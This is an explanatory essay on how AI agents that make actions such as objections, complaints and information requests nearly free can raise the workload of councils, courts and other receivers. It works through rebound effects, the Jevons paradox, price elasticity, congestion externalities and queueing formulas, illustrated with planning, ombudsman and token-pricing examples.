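# Rebound Effects When AI Agents Make Actions Nearly Free

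## What changes when an action costs almost nothing

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take steps by itself, such as browsing, writing, filing or calling other programs. Agents have made many ordinary actions nearly free, such as sending a message, lodging a complaint or requesting a web page. The person or machine that handles these actions often works no faster than before. People tend to do more of whatever gets cheaper, and economists call the share of an expected saving that disappears this way the rebound effect. When many people direct their extra actions at the same office, court or server, its total workload can grow even though each action has become easier to take.

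AI tools have made it easier to object to planning applications in England. Residents can object to a proposed building, and the council's planning officers have to consider what they send. A persuasive objection cites planning policy, which most residents don't know, and many can't afford a consultant who does. Objector, an online service, now writes an objection within minutes for £45, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. General chatbots do it for less. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, a commentary that argues for curbs, describes an extreme case in which one resident sent more than 500 emails objecting to a single housing application in the Midlands, all seemingly AI-generated. They included a 160-page "report", full of errors and irrelevant material, on the applicant's 35-page transport statement. Longwall names neither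 the resident nor the council, so the story depends on its account alone. Its claim that officers must read and record every submission, including those with no planning merit, is easier to accept.

Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that planners took over 60 hours to log and summarize 320 public submissions on three guidance documents, or about 11 minutes each. At that pace, 500 emails would take about 94 hours, though emails from one person about one site would presumably go faster. The council was testing PlanAI, a University of Liverpool tool that summarized all 320 submissions in 16 minutes. But summarizing had taken the planners only about 18 of the 60 hours, and Alexander Lord, one of the tool's developers, said planners will still read each submission when they respond and make decisions.

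The resident in this story is the *sender*, the party that takes an action, and the council is the *receiver*, the party that must process it. The sender's *full cost* is all the money, time, skill, effort and annoyance the action takes. *Friction* is any effort, fee or waiting that deters an action, whether or not anyone designed it to. A planning department is a *shared system*, like a court, an inbox or a code review queue. Many senders draw on its limited capacity, so one sender's 500 emails delay other people's applications.

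Friction used to limit demand on public systems, mostly by accident. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the civic technology group mySociety, describes many dealings with government as "rationed through friction", because people stay away from processes that look slow or seem to need expertise. Freedman's *Drowning in slop* (2026) adds that governments often make processes hard to use on purpose, and design legal routes on the assumption that few eligible people will use them.

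### The sender's entry condition

A simple model of the sender's choice has three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the action succeeds, *b* the benefit if it does, and *c* the full cost of taking it. The sender acts if

p × b > c

Dividing both sides by *b* gives c / b, the lowest chance of success that makes the action worth taking. If a claim is worth $500 to the claimant and filing costs $50 in time and trouble, the claimant files only when the chance of success is above 10%. If an agent cuts the cost to $0.50, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A claimant with a 2% chance, whose claim has an expected value of $10, would not have filed before but now does.

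This condition doesn't include the receiver's cost. Suppose each claim takes $30 of staff time to process. Among claims that only just clear the old threshold, one in ten succeeds, so the receiver spends $300 per success. Among claims that only just clear the new one, one in a thousand succeeds, so the receiver spends $30,000 for every $500 that reaches a claimant. The average claim will be better, since these are the weakest ones worth filing. The number of weak claims that arrive depends on how many people have a chance of success between 0.1% and 10%, which can't be determined from the condition alone. It also requires knowing the price elasticity, the percentage by which actions rise when their full cost falls by one percent.

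Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use a version of the model in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They concede that individuals rarely act in a financially optimal way, since stigma and psychological obstacles also affect what they do, but argue that the model often describes a whole population fairly accurately. One of their supporting examples, which predates AI agents, is that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services.

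The effect of agents is larger than a fall in *c* alone would suggest, for two reasons. First, an agent can also raise *p* or *b*, by writing a more convincing submission or gathering every document that supports a bigger award. Second, the condition assumes that the sender has already thought of acting, but chatbots also suggest the idea. mySociety gives a typical offer: "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?"

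### Which costs agents remove

Researchers on public administration sort the burdens of dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs, and Schmitz and colleagues match each to what agents can do. Agents cut learning costs by putting rules into plain language, checking whether a person qualifies, and watching for entitlements the person has never heard of. They cut compliance costs by drafting legal text, filling in forms, navigating confusing websites, attaching the right documents and tracking deadlines. The psychological costs come largely from repeating the story to each new official, calling to ask about progress, being rejected and trying again. An agent can do all of this without the discouragement that stops many people.

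So far, AI has lowered *c* mainly by making drafting easier. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 recent surges in demand, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. In 87% of them, the surge came from language models making legally sophisticated text easy to produce, and in almost all of them people did the remaining steps by hand. The collection method probably exaggerates this pattern, because officials are more likely to notice a strange 100-page letter than a web form filled in by an agent, which looks like any other. Still, if the pattern is roughly right, *c* will fall further as more people hand over form-filling and follow-up to agents.

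Fees are the clearest example of a cost that remains when an agent does the work. If $20 of the original $50 had been a filing fee, and an agent did everything else for $0.50, the sender would still pay $20.50, and the threshold would fall to only 4.1% instead of 0.1%.

Liability can also survive where rules create it. In a costs decision on a planning appeal in Wiltshire (a ruling on whether one side must pay the other's expenses), the inspector suspected that an objector had used AI to write a long statement full of case law. He said that using AI without declaring it would amount to unreasonable behavior. The Planning Inspectorate, which hears such appeals, asks people who use AI to declare responsibility for the accuracy of what they submit. Longwall proposes extending that guidance, noting that ordinary objections to councils carry no such requirement and that a junk objection has no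 consequences for its sender.

Attention differs from the other things an action requires because the sender can choose not to give it. Reading a 160-page report before sending it would take hours, which only a careful sender would spend. Longwall describes an objector to a 160-home scheme who accidentally sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation instead of the finished letter, which suggests a fairly light final check. The receiver has to do any checking the sender skips. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, reports that some AI-assisted responses took caseworkers significant time just to verify.

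Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general theory on this mismatch. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but human time sets a floor under the cost of verifying the result, so the gap between what machines can produce and what people can afford to check keeps widening. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because the checker may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. The model assumes this human limit, and the Cambridge trial gives a small reason to doubt that it holds everywhere, since one part of the planners' work shrank from hours to minutes. The assumption looks safest where the law or the stakes require a person to read the submission.

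### Good for each sender, bad for all of them

Economists had a theory of costs like these long before AI. In 1937 Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market costs more than the price, because buyers also have to find out what things cost, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. He argued that these transaction costs help explain why firms exist, since a manager who can instruct an employee avoids some of them.

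In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI agents. Coase's list consists largely of human labor that an agent may be able to do at very low marginal cost (the cost of doing it one more time). They expect people to use agents instead of searching, screening and haggling themselves or hiring someone to do it. They think it may matter more that people will attempt things they would never have tried before, because agents lower the threshold of what is "worth doing". An agent can run many negotiations at once, begin them months early and keep going after failures that would exhaust a person.

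The entry condition gives the same result for small stakes. With a 10% chance of success, a $50 action is worth taking only if the benefit exceeds $500, while a $0.50 action is worth taking for any benefit above $5. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild goes further than the chapter, suggesting that once workflows no longer need a person in the loop, much of the return may come from low-stakes, high-volume transactions, some priced below a cent.

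Much of the chapter is hopeful. Easier search should help buyers find better products and make it harder for firms to profit from customers' mistakes. But the chapter also argues that adopting an agent can be rational for every user and still leave everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, once customized cover letters take no effort to write, applications may flood employers, who then pay more to screen them and find it harder to pick the right person.

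A simple example shows why applicants keep sending so many applications. Suppose 100 equally qualified applicants compete for 20 jobs, each worth $500 to whoever gets it. If everyone applies to one job, each employer reads five applications and each applicant has a 20% chance, worth $100. If everyone applies to all 20, each employer reads 100 applications and each application has a 1% chance. There is still one offer for every five applicants, so the applicants gain nothing, while employers have 2,000 applications to read instead of 100. A 1% chance at $500 is worth $5, so this can't last if each application costs $50, but it can at $0.50. An applicant who cuts back to one application while the others still send 20 has only a 1% chance of a job.

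The example assumes a fixed number of jobs and identical applicants. If applicants differ, some of the extra applications will produce better matches, provided employers can still find them among the rest. Many actions also aren't contests. mySociety distinguishes zero-sum dealings, in which one person's success is another's failure, from cases such as state benefits, where one person's claim doesn't defeat another's, and published answers to information requests, which can spare other people from asking. Making actions easier in a zero-sum system only adds to everyone's burden, but in the other cases it may bring in people who were entitled to something all along. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. They cite evidence that algorithmic help with application essays can significantly raise an applicant's chance of being hired, but a gain for the applicants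 who had the help doesn't establish what happens once every applicant has it.

### More actions and heavier actions

When actions become nearly free, a receiver may get more requests, have to do more work on each one, or both. The total workload is the number of requests multiplied by the work per request. Freedom of information requests to UK government bodies rose about 60%, from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025, according to Local Government Lawyer, whose contributors suspect that AI played a part but say its share is uncertain. If each request also took 50% longer to answer, the workload would be 2.4 times what it had been. No one has measured the change in time per request, but the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, does report that requests are becoming more complex. Its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated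 FOI requests* (2026) responds to an increase in both the volume and the complexity of requests that people generate with AI tools.

When writing costs almost nothing, people send longer submissions for the same reason they send more of them. A sender adds another argument if it raises the chance of success enough to justify the effort. For a $500 claim, an argument that takes $20 worth of research has to add more than four percentage points. One that costs five cents has to add only more than a hundredth of a point, so almost any argument is worth including. The planning objector's stray ChatGPT transcript is an example. After getting a draft that covered their own concerns, the resident asked whether there was anything else to add, and the chatbot listed flood risk, heritage, community identity and cumulative impact, none of which the resident had seemed worried about.

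Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases and coded 76 as involving greater complexity and 50 as involving greater volume, with 42 showing both. In 34 cases, requests became more complex without an identified rise in their number, and only eight showed the reverse. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal or statistical claims for these figures, and officials find it easier to blame AI for a bloated letter than for a rise in the number of requests. Harris reports that in the most extreme cases at the Financial Ombudsman Service, claims companies and lawyers have answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

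AI can also make a submission easier to process. Harris says clear, accurate and well-structured complaints help his staff understand the main issue sooner, and that AI helps some vulnerable people explain complicated experiences. He also says long, inaccurate complaints are not yet a major operational problem for the financial sector.

The difference between more submissions and denser ones matters most once a receiver limits how many each applicant can send. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in settings such as patent offices and academic journals, models applicants who face such a cap. Under the cap, they can only improve the content of each submission. The effort of writing limits applicants who work without AI but barely limits those who use it, so submissions get denser. The paper predicts a slower shift in fields that depend on physical work, such as clinical trials,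 because AI can't generate that work.

A fee for each submission works much like a cap on submissions, but it doesn't limit their length. Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information charges €50 for every appeal. A spokesperson said the office had no evidence that automated appeals were a risk, though it had seen a significant increase in the use of AI in submissions and correspondence. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports from internal records that in April the office stopped taking appeals by email. It now accepts them only by post or through a web form that limits the word count. Staff had complained that some appeals were so long that they risked missing the point. The change was partly a precaution, since one official wrote that the office hadn't yet seen many appeals of this kind but had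 "no doubt they are coming".

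## The rebound effect and when it exceeds 100 percent

The entry condition explains why cheaper actions attract weaker claims, but not how many more a council or a court should expect. Economists have argued about a similar question since 1865, when many people in Britain hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer. In *The Coal Question*, William Stanley Jevons (1865) called this hope "a confusion of ideas" and argued that using coal more economically would raise total consumption. Economists now call this outcome backfire or the Jevons paradox.

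Jevons treated an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. When blast furnaces need less coal to make the same amount of iron, their owners' profits rise and attract new investors. The price of pig iron then falls, demand grows, and the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the old ones saved. He reported that in Scotland the coal needed per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while total consumption had grown tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. He didn't extend the argument to household coal, about a third of the national total, because he thought most of what families saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

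Jevons's history of the steam engine comes closest to the case of AI agents. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". He estimated that engine efficiency later rose ten- to fifteenfold in less than a century (a later edition of *The Coal Question* has "at least ten-fold"), and engines spread to mines, waterworks and factories. Cost limited planning objections in much the same way when a persuasive one required a consultant.

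### The revival in the 1980s

The argument returned after the oil crises of the 1970s, when American regulators were setting efficiency standards for household appliances. Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, objected that forecasters derived the savings "mechanically", assuming that a 1% gain in efficiency would cut energy demand by 1%. But people run an appliance more when it costs less to run. Khazzoom added that they also buy more appliances and more of the equipment that goes with them, so indiscriminate standards would backfire. He favored combining selective standards with higher prices.

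Besen and Johnson (1981) pointed out in their reply, *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, that a compulsory standard makes an appliance more expensive to buy. They argued that the standard must raise the combined cost of buying and running the appliance, so people will use it less and energy consumption will fall, though they allowed for exceptions. This objection hardly applies to AI agents, because nobody has to use one, and people who choose to presumably find that their full cost has gone down.

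Leonard Brookes, then chief economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, went further than Khazzoom and argued that greater efficiency would raise energy demand across the whole economy. In 1992 the economist Harry Saunders named this idea the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and showed that it holds in standard growth models under a wide range of assumptions. In those models, efficiency makes energy cheaper relative to labor and machinery and speeds up growth, which requires more energy.

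Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, are skeptical of such models. Saunders's simplest one treats energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for all others, and that assumption itself makes backfire possible. If production instead needs energy and other inputs in fixed proportions, the rebound is zero. Because different assumptions can produce nearly any answer, the size of the rebound has to be measured.

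### The formula

The usual measure of rebound is

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Gillingham and colleagues give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model should save 10, but its owner runs it a little more, which uses 1. The actual saving is 9, so the rebound is 1 − 9/10, or 10%. If the extra use were 10, the rebound would be 100% and the new model would save nothing. A rebound above 100%, which means total electricity use rises, is called backfire.

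The price elasticity determines the result. Let *e* be the efficiency of a tool, meaning how much output people get from one unit of the resource it uses. If the resource's price stays the same and is the only cost, doubling *e* halves the cost of each unit of output. With a constant price elasticity ε, the output people want grows in proportion to e^ε. Dividing that output by *e* gives the amount of the resource it takes to produce it, so

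resource use is proportional to e^(ε − 1)

When efficiency rises by 1%, the expected saving is about 1% and the actual saving is about (1 − ε)%, where ε is the elasticity of demand. The rebound is therefore 1 − (1 − ε), or ε. An elasticity of 0.5 means that increased demand cancels half the expected saving. Backfire, a rise in total resource use, requires an elasticity above 1. Jevons's comparison with tolls, where a lower charge can bring in more revenue, depends on the same condition.

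Jevons's Scottish figures would imply a very high elasticity. Efficiency roughly tripled and coal use rose tenfold, and 3^(ε − 1) equals 10 when ε is about 3.1. But that calculation holds only if cheaper smelting caused all of the iron trade's growth, and the writer Jevons quotes on the subject attributes the growth to the new process only "in some part".

For large gains, the rebound no longer equals ε. If efficiency rises by a factor of *m*, the rebound is (m^ε − 1) ÷ (m − 1). With an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundredfold gain, the rebound is only 9%, because the expected saving is 99% and the actual saving is still 90%. Backfire still requires an elasticity above 1.

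### When the load falls on someone else

In Jevons's example, the furnace that becomes efficient is also the furnace that burns the coal. When a resident uses an agent to write to the council, the writing becomes efficient and the reading doesn't. If the sender's full cost falls by a factor of *m* and the work per action stays the same, the load grows in step with the number of actions, so

receiver's load is proportional to m^ε

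The exponent is now ε instead of ε − 1, because the receiver has no efficiency gain to divide by. Load therefore rises whenever ε is above zero, which only requires that some people act more often when acting becomes easier. Rebound in the ordinary sense is undefined here, because its formula divides by the expected saving, and nobody expected the council to save any work.

The table shows what happens after a hundredfold fall in the sender's cost.

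| Price elasticity | Number of actions, and receiver's load | Senders' total spending | Rebound in senders' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times as high | 1.6% of what it was | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 3.2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 100 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times as high | 1,009% |

In the middle row, senders save money, but the receiver's costs rise by more. Suppose 1,000 people a year each file a claim at a full cost of $50, and each claim takes $30 of the receiver's staff time. The senders spend $50,000 and the receiver spends $30,000. If the cost of filing then falls to $0.50 and the number of claims rises to 10,000, the senders spend $5,000 and the receiver spends $300,000. The combined cost rises from $80,000 to $305,000, but a study of the senders alone would report a rebound of 9% and a saving of 90%.

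The receiver can respond by working faster. If its productivity rises by a factor of *r* and the work in each submission grows by a factor of *h*, the load in staff time changes by a factor of h × m^ε ÷ r. With an elasticity of 0.5 and submissions no longer than before, the receiver in the example needs a tenfold gain in productivity to keep up. The Cambridge planners' summarizing tool would have cut their 60 hours of work to about 42, a 1.4-fold gain. After a hundredfold fall in the cost of writing to the council, an elasticity of 0.08 would cancel that gain.

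### Why the number of actions doesn't grow forever

If the cost goes all the way to zero, the formula gives an infinite number of actions, so elasticity can't stay constant that far down. Once people have enough of something, a lower price doesn't make them consume much more of it. Agricultural productivity rose enormously during the twentieth century and food became cheaper, but people didn't eat many times more, and farming's share of American jobs fell from 40% in 1900 to less than 2% in 2024.

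For claims, satiation depends on how many people have something worth claiming. Suppose 1,000 people each have a possible $500 claim, and their chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If filing costs $50, everyone with a chance above 10% files, which is 900 people. At $0.50, 999 file. The load rises by 11% after a hundredfold fall in cost, an elasticity of about 0.02. If instead 900 of the 1,000 have chances between 0.1% and 10%, and only 100 have better ones, the same fall in cost raises the number of claims tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. A receiver who already hears from nearly everyone with a case therefore faces a much smaller increase than one whose forms have kept most of them away.

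Agents can also enlarge the pool by suggesting claims, and one person can want to send many messages, like the resident with 500 emails.

Contests behave differently, because senders keep adding entries until each is worth no more than it costs. In the earlier example, 100 applicants compete for 20 jobs worth $500 each, or $10,000 in total. Ignoring the chance that one applicant wins two jobs, it pays to apply at $50 an application until there are 200 applications. At $0.50, it would pay until there were 20,000, which is an elasticity of exactly 1, and the applicants as a group would still spend $10,000. But the count can rise only tenfold, to 2,000, because by then all 100 applicants have applied to all 20 employers.

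A remaining fee also limits the increase in claims. In the earlier example with a $20 filing fee, the full cost falls from $50 to $20.50, a factor of 2.4 instead of 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of claims rises by 56% instead of tenfold. Making the agent free would add about 1% more claims.

Some rules cap the number of actions. A taxpayer files one return a year, no matter how cheap preparation becomes. If 90% of the people who could file already do, the number of returns can rise by at most 11%, though each return may still get longer.

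### How large rebounds are in practice

Most measurements of rebound concern energy. The simplest kind is the direct rebound effect, which *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect* (Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville, 2009) describes as the increase in people's use of an energy service, such as heating, when efficiency makes it cheaper. People may also spend the money they save on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. Lower demand for fuel reduces its price, which encourages others to buy it, and greater productivity may lead to faster economic growth. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of these effects.

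Researchers usually estimate the direct effect from people's reactions to fuel prices, assuming that drivers respond to a more efficient car as they would to cheaper fuel. In the studies from rich countries that Gillingham and colleagues found most reliable, the elasticities for electricity, gasoline and driving generally imply direct rebounds of 5% to 40%, and most fall between 5% and 25%. These are mainly short- and medium-run figures. The long-run response is probably larger, because people have time to change cars or move house, but it is harder to measure.

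The elasticity of a single good can also change a lot over time. One study in their review estimated the short-run elasticity of American gasoline demand at 0.21 to 0.34 in the late 1970s but only 0.03 to 0.08 in the early 2000s. A forecaster who assumed the earlier elasticity was permanent would have overestimated the later one by a factor of about four.

Estimates for the whole economy are larger and much less certain. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies. In 21 of them, researchers simulated an economy with and without an efficiency gain, and the average rebound was 58%, with a median of 55%. The other 12 used various methods and averaged 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings, but they acknowledge that individual results vary widely. The simulated estimates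 range from about 12% to above 200% when researchers vary the assumptions, and a statistical study of 40 countries and regions estimated −2,716% for Brazil.

Gillingham and colleagues place less trust in simulations, because they depend on parameters that nobody has measured well. Even so, their own guess is not far from the simulated results. In most cases they don't expect the total rebound to exceed 60%, made up of 30% for consumers' responses, 25% for lower energy prices and 5% for growth. They disagree with Brockway and colleagues mainly about how seriously to take the possibility of rebounds near or above 100%. Brockway and colleagues cite one promising American study that found a rebound of about 100% after four years. Agreement between simulations is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of them share the same basic structure. In 2009, Steve Sorrell reviewed the case for backfire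 and found mostly rhetoric, anecdote and restrictive models, along with signs that economy-wide rebounds were larger than people usually assumed.

So the energy evidence gives little support to the claim that greater efficiency normally raises total use. An elasticity of 0.05 to 0.40 leaves most of the energy saving intact, but after a hundredfold fall in the sender's cost, the same range would raise a receiver's load to between 1.26 and about 6 times its previous level. This calculation is only illustrative, because the energy studies observed price changes far smaller than a hundredfold, and there's no particular reason why complaining to a council should be as elastic as driving.

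Estimating an elasticity requires both the change in cost and the change in the number of actions, and direct evidence on actions usually lacks one of them. For example, reports rose by 33% after Boston introduced its app for requesting city services. If the app halved the full cost of a report, the elasticity was about 0.4. If it cut the cost by 90%, the elasticity was about 0.12. A hundredfold fall in cost would increase reports more than sixfold at the first elasticity, but would less than double them at the second.

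Gillingham and colleagues also object to treating rebound as a failure, because people who drive more when driving is cheaper are getting something they want. They think governments should count this as a benefit unless the rebound has severe external costs, meaning costs that fall on others. With energy, those costs are mainly pollution. With claims and complaints, the person who files an extra one pays almost nothing for the work of handling it, so severe external costs could easily be the normal case.

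### Cheaper tokens and bigger AI bills

AI has become a popular example of the Jevons paradox. Providers price language models by the token, the basic unit of text a model processes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this "Jevons paradox in action". Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450%.

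The two figures from the Silicon Data index cover different periods, so we can't calculate an elasticity from them. Bain's figures cover the same year. Growth of 450% means 5.5 times as many tokens, which at half the price cost 2.75 times as much in total. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5, far above anything in the energy studies and well into backfire.

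But the models also got better during that year. Bain's analysts say that companies felt compelled to upgrade to newer models instead of keeping the old ones and saving money. Agents took on more complex tasks, which use more tokens per request, and teams that saw them succeed asked for more. Suppose that token use would have tripled in 2025 even if prices hadn't moved. The price cut would then explain only the rise from 3 to 5.5 times the original level, and the elasticity would be about 0.87, too low for backfire. If token use would have grown by a factor of more than 2.75 at constant prices, the elasticity was below 1, and the price cut by itself saved companies money. Neither Slok nor Bain shows whether it would have grown that much.

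Managers also created some of the demand. Rogelberg describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employees at companies such as Meta and Amazon ran up their AI use because their employers encouraged it. Uber went through its annual AI budget in four months and, according to Bloomberg, now limits spending to $1,500 per employee per month. Employees with a usage target will use more tokens at almost any price. When the price falls, employees at a spending limit will use more tokens for the same money, which looks like an elasticity of 1 but results from the limit.

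Energy researchers ran into the same difficulty with household appliances. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a costless gain in efficiency that leaves the rest of the product unchanged from a gain that comes "bundled" with other changes. In one field experiment, households that received more efficient washing machines washed more clothes, but the new machines were also larger and gentler on fabric. In Mexico, electricity use rose after a program replaced old air conditioners with efficient ones, perhaps partly because the new ones were more pleasant to use. A new AI model that is both cheaper and more capable than the last is a clear example of a bundled gain.

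Rising totals elsewhere have the same weakness. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite Google's own figures, which put its 2024 emissions 51% above 2019 levels despite efficiency improvements and renewable energy purchases. Those figures don't show how much of the increase came from efficiency and how much from growth that Google would have had anyway. Slok points out that call-center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled over the past decade even though AI can automate 86% of customer service tasks, but most of that decade had passed before chatbots could do the work.

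A cleaner test would cut the price of one unchanged model for some customers but not others, and compare how much each group uses it. Even that would measure the price elasticity of token use, while a receiver needs to know the price elasticity of actions. An agent that spends longer checking and redrafting an appeal uses many more tokens but still sends one appeal. If token use rose 450%, a planning department could receive 5.5 times as many letters, or the same number of letters with more drafting behind each.

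## Congestion and the cost each user imposes on others

A price elasticity gives the number of extra actions, but the harm they do depends on how busy the receiver already is. Ten more letters a week hardly matter to a planning office with idle staff, but they can delay every application at an office that is barely keeping up with its work.

Economists distinguish the *private marginal cost* of an action, which is the cost of one more such action to the person who takes it, from the *social marginal cost*, which is the cost to everyone, including that person. The difference is an externality, called a *congestion externality* when it consists of delay or expense for other users of the same system. People weigh the benefit of acting against only the private cost, so they use a shared system more than they would if they bore the whole cost.

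### Two roads

The classic illustration is in Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), where carts choose between two roads to the same town. Frank Knight reworked it in 1924 with trucks choosing between a broad road with a bad surface and a good road narrow enough to clog.

Suppose 1,000 drivers make the trip every morning. The broad road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow one takes 20 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 20 cars on it. Drivers choose the narrow road as long as it is faster, so 800 of them end up there, when it also takes 60 minutes. The narrow road then saves no one any time. If only 400 drivers used it, their trip would take 40 minutes and the other 600 drivers would still need 60. The total would fall from 60,000 minutes to 52,000, and nobody's trip would take longer than before.

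Drivers don't reach this better arrangement on their own because each ignores the delay they cause others. A driver who joins 800 others on the narrow road expects a 60-minute trip. The extra car also slows each of the 800 by three seconds, which adds up to 40 minutes, so the social marginal cost is 100 minutes. With 400 cars, the trip takes 40 minutes and the delay to others is 20 minutes, so the social marginal cost is 60 minutes, the same as the travel time on the broad road.

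*Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald 2013) recounts that Pigou tried to use a road example to show that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much even when they harm no one else. Knight showed that the example didn't support this, because the drivers do harm one another, and that a private owner of the narrow road would charge a toll equal to the cost of the delay each truck causes. Pigou dropped the example from his second edition, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

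Vickrey (1965), in *Pricing as a Tool in Coordination of Local Transportation*, gave a formula for the delay each driver imposes on others. The average delay per car is z = a × q^k, where *q* is the number of cars per hour and *a* and *k* are constants. The total delay is then a × q^(k+1), and one more car raises it by (k + 1) × z. The driver bears *z* of that, and the other drivers together bear *k* times as much. With a *k* of 4, a driver who loses ten minutes in traffic adds 40 minutes to the combined delay of everyone else. Vickrey reported that a fixed *k* fits the data well between about 60% and 95% of a road's capacity, and that closer to capacity *k* grows without limit.

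The two-road result assumes that drivers spread out until neither road is faster. People do this reasonably well, but AI agents may not. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents play a two-road game. When the instructions included one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't converge on one road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The study tested one game with one wording, but it suggests that agents running on the same model can cause congestion in a system with plenty of room.

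### The commons

Knight's solution needs an owner who can charge users or refuse them, and many shared systems have no such owner. Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin concluded that such resources need either private ownership or rules backed by coercion.

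Elinor Ostrom replied to Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without a private owner or a distant government in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that users helped write, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Hardin's herders seem bound to overgraze their pasture partly because he gave them no way to talk to each other.

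A small open-source software project, where a few dozen contributors know one another, meets most of Ostrom's conditions, but a complaints office or a court meets few of them. The people who send it submissions are strangers who can't see how much the others send, and the law often requires it to accept everybody. Agents may also weaken the kind of limit Törbel relied on. Winter fodder was expensive, which capped each family's summer herd without anyone having to judge whether the family deserved more. The effort of writing a long objection used to cap submissions in a similar way.

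The comparison with a pasture is also limited because overgrazed land can take years to recover, while most queues clear once the extra requests stop.

### The simplest queue

The pasture doesn't show how quickly delay builds up, and a queue does. Suppose requests reach an office at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and a single clerk who handles them in order can deal with an average of μ per day. If handling times also vary at random in the standard way (an exponential distribution), the mean time a request spends in the system, from arrival to completion, is

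W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The formula follows from two equations. Let *L* be the average number of requests in the office, including the one on the clerk's desk. A new request waits for those *L* and then for its own handling, each of which takes 1/μ on average, so W = (L + 1) ÷ μ. *L* also equals the arrival rate times the average time each request stays, so L = λ × W. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for *W* gives the formula.

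If a system can handle 100 requests a day and 80 arrive, a request spends 0.05 days in the system. If 95 arrive, it spends 0.2 days there, so a 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the time.

The same equations give the externality. Since L = λ ÷ (μ − λ), the office holds four requests on average at 80 arrivals a day and 19 at 95. One more arrival a day raises *L* by μ ÷ (μ − λ)², which is the total time it adds for everyone. Subtracting the newcomer's own time, 1 ÷ (μ − λ), leaves the delay imposed on others:

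λ ÷ (μ − λ)²

| Arrivals per day (capacity 100) | Sender's own time | Delay imposed on others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 0.02 days |
| 80 | 0.05 days | 0.2 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 3.8 days |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 days |

At 80 arrivals, the sender bears a fifth of the delay their request causes, and at 95, a twentieth. The ratio between the two columns, λ ÷ (μ − λ), plays the same role as Vickrey's *k* and also grows without limit near capacity. A flat price can't reflect the harm, because the same request can delay others very little on one day and by several days on another. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to shared servers that run language models, where two jobs with the same number of tokens can delay other customers by very different amounts depending on when they arrive.

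Longer requests also increase delays. In the formula, more requests raise λ and more complex ones lower μ. Starting from 80 arrivals a day and a capacity of 100, 20% more requests lengthen the time in the system from 0.05 to 0.25 days, and requests that each take 20% longer to handle lengthen it to 0.3 days. If both happen, the office receives 96 requests a day but can handle only about 83, so the backlog grows by about 13 a day for as long as this lasts.

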